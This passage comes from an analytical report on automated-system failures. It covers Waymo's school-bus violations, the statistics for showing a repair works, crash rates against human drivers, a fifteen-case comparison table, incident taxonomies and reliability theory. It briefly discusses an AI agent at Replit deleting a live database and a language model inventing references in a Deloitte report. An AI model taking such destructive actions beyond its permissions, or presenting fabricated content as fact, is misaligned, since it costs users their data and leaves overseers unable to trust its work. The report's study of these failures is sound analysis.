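violations, and chance cannot plausibly explain a fall from 30 to none. But this assumes that the district was still looking for violations and issuing citations in the same way, and that Waymo's cars still met as many school buses. A citation also requires someone to record the violation. NHTSA has not yet confirmed that the violations stopped.

### What would show that a repair works

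The simplest evidence that a repair worked is a comparison of failure rates before and after it, where the rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times the system encountered the situation. Suppose a fleet illegally passes stopped school buses 20 times in the term before a repair and 5 times in the term after (the numbers are invented). If it encountered 4,000 stopped school buses in each term, the failure rate fell from 0.5% to 0.125%. If it encountered only 1,000 in the second term, because of holidays or new routes, the rate stayed at 0.5%. Waymo does not seem to have published how many stopped school buses its cars encounter.

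The comparison also needs enough failures to rule out luck. With equal exposure, and no real change, each failure is as likely to fall in the first period as in the second. A drop from 4 failures to 2 would then happen by chance about a third of the time:

(1 + 6 + 15) ÷ 2⁶ = 22 ÷ 64 ≈ 34%.

A drop from 20 to 10 is also a 50% reduction, but luck would produce a drop at least that large only about 5% of the time.

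If there are no failures at all after the repair, the number of successful encounters sets a limit on the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is p and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean record at that rate must be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

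The fleet needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700 encounters.

These encounters have to be varied as well as numerous. Passing the same bus on the same street three thousand times shows little about how the software will handle a bus on a hill, at dusk, or half hidden by a lorry. Engineers can replay the recorded incidents through the new software, but they may have adjusted it until it passed those scenes. A better test uses variants they did not see while writing the repair. For the school buses, these might include a stop arm that is slow to extend, a bus on the far side of a wide road, and a remote worker who gives the wrong answer. In NHTSA's obscured-camera test, which was a variant of this kind, the Autopilot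 update made no measurable difference to when warnings began.

A repair can also cause the opposite error. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles had a purpose, and a car that never moves while a bus is nearby may block the bus or a fire engine. Testers need to count such blockages too.

Regulators do not always require evidence of this kind before closing an investigation. In April 2026 NHTSA ended its investigation of a Tesla function that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Cars using the function had hit gates, garage doors and parked cars. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency cited Tesla's software fixes and the low number and severity of the incidents, but added that it had not found the function free of defects. Closing the investigation was reasonable for minor damage in car parks, but the same evidence would be weak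 support for a repair meant to protect children crossing a road.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo answers criticism of individual failures by pointing to its overall record. In December 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. BGR cites a claim of 80% fewer injury crashes of any severity. Analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the general claim, according to NPR. Outside analysts depend largely on Waymo for crash reports and mileage data, though Waymo sends the reports to a regulator that can penalise false ones.

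The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. An average for all drivers includes drunk and sleepy ones, and old cars without automatic brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder comparison. The roads must match too, because crashes differ between city streets and freeways, and Waymo carried no passengers on freeways until November 2025. Minor crashes may bias the comparison against Waymo, since people often do not report them to the police, while a robotaxi company must report many of them. A gap of 80 to 90% is probably too large for these problems to reverse, but they make the exact figure uncertain.

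Deaths are too rare to give as clear an answer. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million vehicle miles on US roads, and Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. A fleet with the average death rate would have a 30% chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below average.

The safety case for driver assistance is much weaker than the one for Waymo. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by Cicchino at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only features such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates, and the institute concluded that they were mainly a convenience. The study covered models from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

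Even a large advantage over human drivers can hide a specific failure. Suppose that human drivers and a driverless fleet each cover 100 million miles (the numbers are invented):

| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Involving drink, speeding or distraction | 60 | 3 |
| Other ordinary traffic | 39 | 13 |
| Near stopped school buses | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

A fleet could have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but four times as many near school buses. Its advantage would come from avoiding common dangers, such as drunk driving, and the rare situation it handles badly would barely affect the total. Waymo's actual school-bus violations did not affect its injury rate, because the cars hit nobody.

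If Waymo's cars are much safer overall than human drivers, stopping them for eight hours a day, as Austin asked, would put some passengers at greater risk by moving them into human-driven cars. That is a reason not to suspend the whole service, but Waymo could still have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops during those hours until it had shown that the repair worked, much as it later kept them away from roads likely to flood.

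## What the failures have in common

A bank or a hospital can learn from Waymo's school-bus repair only if its failures have something in common with Waymo's. The table compares fifteen cases on six possible patterns. "Established" means an investigator, regulator or court found the pattern, a published measurement showed it, or the company admitted it. "Argued" means incomplete or disputed evidence points to the pattern. "Absent" means nothing on record points to it, though for the chatbots and agents that may only be because nobody disclosed enough. The marks are judgements, and some of the "argued" ones are close calls.

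| Case | Conditions differed from training or testing | Wrong target or rule | Costs of errors badly balanced | Human check could not work as assumed | Use grew faster than evidence | Noticed or repaired late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise crashes | Established | Established | Argued | Established | Argued | Established |
| Tesla Autopilot crashes | Argued | Argued | Argued | Established | Argued | Established |
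| Uber test car | Argued | Absent | Argued | Established | Argued | Absent |
| Tesla rolling stop | Absent | Established | Absent | Argued | Absent | Established |
| Cruise dragging | Argued | Established | Argued | Established | Argued | Absent |
| Waymo in the blackout | Established | Established | Argued | Established | Argued | Absent |
| Waymo and school buses | Absent | Established | Argued | Argued | Argued | Established |
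| Fraud monitors in 2020 | Established | Absent | Argued | Argued | Absent | Argued |
| Zillow Offers | Established | Argued | Argued | Argued | Established | Established |
| Health-cost algorithm | Absent | Established | Absent | Established | Argued | Established |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Established | Established |
| Air Canada chatbot | Absent | Argued | Absent | Established | Absent | Argued |
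| Deloitte report | Absent | Absent | Absent | Established | Absent | Established |
| Replit deletion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Established | Argued | Absent |
| Medicare portal | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued | Argued | Established |

### Which patterns recur

A change in conditions is established in four cases, and in each the change could be measured: the Fords' speed compared with the test speeds, the number of traffic lights out at once, the online share of spending, and the growth in house prices. For the Epic model, a change has been argued but not established, because the definition of sepsis changed along with the patients. The rolling stop does not fit this pattern, because Tesla's cars rolled through exactly the junctions Tesla intended them to. As far as anyone knows, the four chatbot and agent cases don't fit either, since a language model can invent a reference under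 ordinary conditions.

Wrong rules or targets are confirmed in five vehicle cases and in the health-cost algorithm. Vehicles may make up most of these cases because US law requires manufacturers to describe defects in recall filings, whereas banks don't have to publish the rules in their fraud monitors.

Nine cases include arguments that a company's threshold struck the wrong balance between missed detections and false alarms, but none establishes this. Doing so would require knowing how serious each kind of error is, and none of these records gives both. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a British case that comes closer. A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by foreign students, and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. The Home Office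 began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results, and the head of the National Audit Office later criticised it for not working equally hard to protect students who had not cheated.

The human check is the only pattern that appears in every case, partly because an error that a person catches in time usually leaves no failure to document. The differences between the checks are more informative than how often the pattern appears. Cruise's remote workers had no time to intervene, Uber's operator was not watching, and Waymo had too few people answering requests. Doctors had the health-cost algorithm's scores but corrected little of its bias. Air Canada's customer had no reason to suspect that a second check was necessary.

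Zillow and Epic are the only cases where dated figures show that growth ran ahead of the evidence. In its last full quarter of buying, Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold, and hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's model before the Michigan test. The other companies have not published enough about what they knew at launch to show whether they did the same.

Late discovery or repair is the only pattern established across vehicles, finance, medicine and language models. The delays range from about two weeks for Ford to learn of the San Antonio crash to several years for the health-cost algorithm. Obvious failures, such as a deleted database or a street full of stopped cars, were discovered promptly. Cruise's staff also knew about the dragging within hours, but regulators learned of it late.

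### How published classifications compare

Raji and colleagues sorted 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures. They classed the Epic model as an engineering failure, an example of too little testing before use. They put the Uber crash and a fatal Tesla crash under missing safety features, and considered the lack of safeguards more serious than the cars' failure to detect a pedestrian or a truck. Both placements agree with the table, but the table has no column for two of their categories, impossible tasks (such as predicting criminality from a face) and overstated claims (which would cover NHTSA's complaint about the name "Autopilot").

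The AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports, has a classification of technical causes called GMF (goals, methods and failures). *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) applied it to 41 incidents. Because outsiders seldom know the exact cause, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", much like "established" and "argued" above. About half the labels were only potential, and the average incident had 3.78 technical causes. The database's *GMF* page lists generalisation failure, in which a model does badly on cases unlike its training examples, as the most common known cause, with 68 known incidents and 24 potential ones.

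That puts far more weight on changed conditions than the table does. One reason may be that GMF covers only technical causes, so annotators have no label for a distracted driver or a rushed expansion. Another may be that they work largely from news stories. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) studied 150 failures in software that combines several AI components, and accepted only incidents with a documented root cause. It attributed 11 of the 150 (7.3%) to a mismatch between users' queries and the stored documents, which is the kind of distribution shift it names. These systems are very different from cars, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that distribution shift is easier to propose from a news report than to confirm from an engineer's report.

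*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents by what went wrong between the system and the people using or encountering it. It lists Replit's deletion under insufficient control, the Deloitte report under undetected errors, and the fatal Tesla trip in Williston, Florida, under dependency. These placements match the columns on human checks and late discovery. Each of the paper's twelve failure modes occurred both when a person took part at every step and when the system acted on its own, so putting a person in the loop does not remove any of them.

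*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents and found that the most common failure mode was malicious use, such as deepfake fraud, with 198 occurrences. Hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact, had 56. None of the fifteen cases in the table resulted from someone using an AI system to harm others.

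Studies of this kind often measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of incidents and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, has a conventional minimum of 0.80. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, alpha for failure modes was below that minimum, and the paper treats its findings about them as provisional.

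| Study | Sample | Coding method | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | 283 cases | Repeated rounds of tagging and regrouping | No figure |
| Pittaras and McGregor | 41 incidents | Experts label causes as known or potential | No figure |
| Li and colleagues | 499 generative AI incidents | Two coders, 14 failure modes | Settled by consensus |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 incidents with AI agents, broadly defined | Two coders, 12 failure modes | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93, on 139 incidents |
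| *Compound AI System Reliability* | 150 incidents with a known root cause | Two researchers, 23 failure modes | Kappa 0.84 |
| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | 1,331 incidents involving children | Coders, then consensus | Alpha below 0.80 for failure modes, on 150 incidents |

High agreement between coders shows only that the categories are clear. Two coders who read the same news story can agree on a cause that neither could check, and that cause may be wrong.

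### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written partly in response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that serious accidents are almost inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled one, each step sets off the next before anyone can intervene. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow blamed serious management failures, rather than these properties, for the Bhopal gas leak, the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl.

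Other researchers replied by studying organisations that seemed to contradict him. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises a 1991 paper by La Porte and Consolini, based on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at an electricity company. All three ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled operations, yet were far more reliable than theory predicted. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists some habits that may explain this: backup channels, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, learning from near misses, and imagining failures before they happen. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation.

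The San Francisco blackout fits the first half of Perrow's theory. Waymo reported no broken part. A power cut, a cautious rule and a limited number of remote workers combined to block the streets. But the coupling was fairly loose, because a stopped car can wait, and Waymo had time to suspend the service and bring its cars back in stages. The research on reliable organisations points more specifically to the value of rehearsal. Waymo had a procedure for a dark traffic light, but rehearsing with hundreds of simultaneous requests for help would probably have exposed the backlog.

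Replit's deletion is the reverse case, tightly coupled but not complex. Nothing stood between the agent's command and the live records, and anyone could foresee that an agent with permission to change a database might delete it. Perrow's theory therefore does not apply, but research on reliable organisations does, because the backup saved Lemkin's data and a separate test database would have kept the agent away from the live records.

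The reply to Perrow does better on both cases, though partly through hindsight, since after any accident somebody can name a rehearsal that should have taken place. The research also began with organisations that had succeeded so far, so it is hard to tell whether their habits caused the success. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both schools for narrow definitions and for confusing reliability with safety. The rolling stop function shows the difference, since it may have worked reliably while breaking the law at each junction.

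*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) tries to reconcile the two theories. Good habits can keep a hazardous operation safe, but those habits erode, and eventually an unlikely event causes the accident that Perrow predicted. Uber's decision to cut its test crews from two people to one, less than five months before the crash in Tempe, looks like this kind of erosion.

### Whether famous cases mislead

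The cases in the table are famous ones, so they may not be typical of AI failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database is neither complete nor representative, because it relies on media reports, which favour surprising or controversial events and are almost all in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6% of its incidents. Those shares may reflect how much people write about the two companies as well as how often their systems fail.

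Even the counts are hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. They searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. But a single entry can describe many people, and they estimated that the twelve entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 individual harms.

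A sample of failures also contains no successes to compare them with. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 deployed systems rely on a weak human check, and that 2% of systems fail whether the check is weak or strong. Then 12 of the 20 failures, or 60%, would involve a weak check, even though weak checks did not make failure more likely.

The objection is right about frequency, and the table does not show that human checks fail in most deployed systems. It is weaker against the claim that the patterns are real, because some of the evidence does not depend on famous cases. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target of the health-cost algorithm, and its bias fell by 84%. Lee and colleagues found that the same drivers reacted later with automation on than with it off.

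There is also some evidence that finding more incidents would change the counts more than the types of failure. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had not picked up, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as they included. But all 23 fitted the existing categories.

### Whether "distribution shift" explains anything

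No two situations are identical, so after any failure someone can find a difference between the training data and the case that went wrong. If any difference were enough, the term would apply to every failure and so wouldn't help explain any of them. This objection applies to much of the writing about AI incidents, including some GMF labels marked as only potential.

A claim of distribution shift should name the condition that changed, show the change in data that do not depend on the failure, and show that the system gets worse when that condition changes and little else does. The case of the fraud monitors meets the first two requirements, because official statistics recorded the move to online shopping, but it only partly meets the third, because thieves could also have changed their methods over the same period. For Zillow, sales figures and the company's own accounts confirm the slowdown,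 but the company decided to raise its offers at about the same time, which makes the effect of the slowdown harder to isolate.

The Cruise crash meets only the first requirement. It was unusual for a pedestrian to be thrown into the car's path, but nobody has shown that the software would have detected her in a more ordinary position under the car. The rolling stop meets none of the requirements. The concept is more useful because it does not apply to every failure.

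### Whether these were ordinary management or software failures

A GitLab engineer deleted a live database in 2017 with no AI agent involved, and a badly edited web page could have given the same refund advice as Air Canada's chatbot. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of services that run AI models for customers, supports this objection. It sorted 156 incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the software that runs the model, and none of these categories concerns what a model has learned.

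*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety depends as much on organisations as on technology. It says that people knew about the hazards before disasters such as Challenger and Bhopal but did not act on them, and that accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. The paper applies this to the health-cost algorithm, whose developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of target was hiding it.

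One way to test the objection is to ask whether each failure would remain if a conventional program or a person replaced the learned model. The Replit failure and the rolling stop would. The Fords' failure to recognise a stopped car probably would not remain in the same form, because it came from software that has to interpret images. The Epic model's reliance on doctors' orders also came from learning. Zillow is a mixed case, because the model made a forecasting error and managers made it more expensive.

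The objection is largely correct, but it does not invalidate the patterns. Only the first column, on changed conditions, is specific to systems that learn from data, and even an old-fashioned pricing formula can go out of date. The failures in the other five columns could occur in any automated system. Companies can therefore borrow remedies that already work elsewhere, such as separate test databases, backups and independent testing before expansion.

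### What each pattern predicts

If the patterns do more than describe past failures, they should make predictions that can turn out to be wrong:

| Pattern | Prediction before a failure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions differ | Errors rise most at the sites, speeds or times least like those in the tests | Errors are the same everywhere |
| Wrong target or rule | Better sensors or more data leave the harm unchanged | Harm falls as accuracy improves |
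| Error costs badly balanced | After complaints about one kind of error, the company moves the threshold and the other kind rises | Both kinds fall together |
| Human check cannot work | Staff miss errors that testers plant, and miss more as the system becomes more reliable | Staff catch planted errors as often after a year as in the first week |
| Use grows faster than evidence | Harm per use rises after each expansion | Harm per use stays level or falls |
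| Late discovery or repair | Outsiders report the failure first, and it recurs before the repair | The company's own monitoring finds the first case |

Companies could test most of these predictions with data they already hold. For phantom braking, Tesla would need to count the obstacles its system missed before and after its updates. Testing whether people catch a system's errors takes more effort, because someone has to plant the errors, which would be dangerous on a public road.

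The cost of late discovery is the easiest to estimate in advance. It is roughly the number of uses per day, multiplied by the failure rate and by the number of days until the repair. If people use a system 5,000 times a day and it fails once in 10,000 uses, a delay of 83 days, as in the Medicare case, allows

5,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × 83 ≈ 42

failures. A delay of two days allows one.
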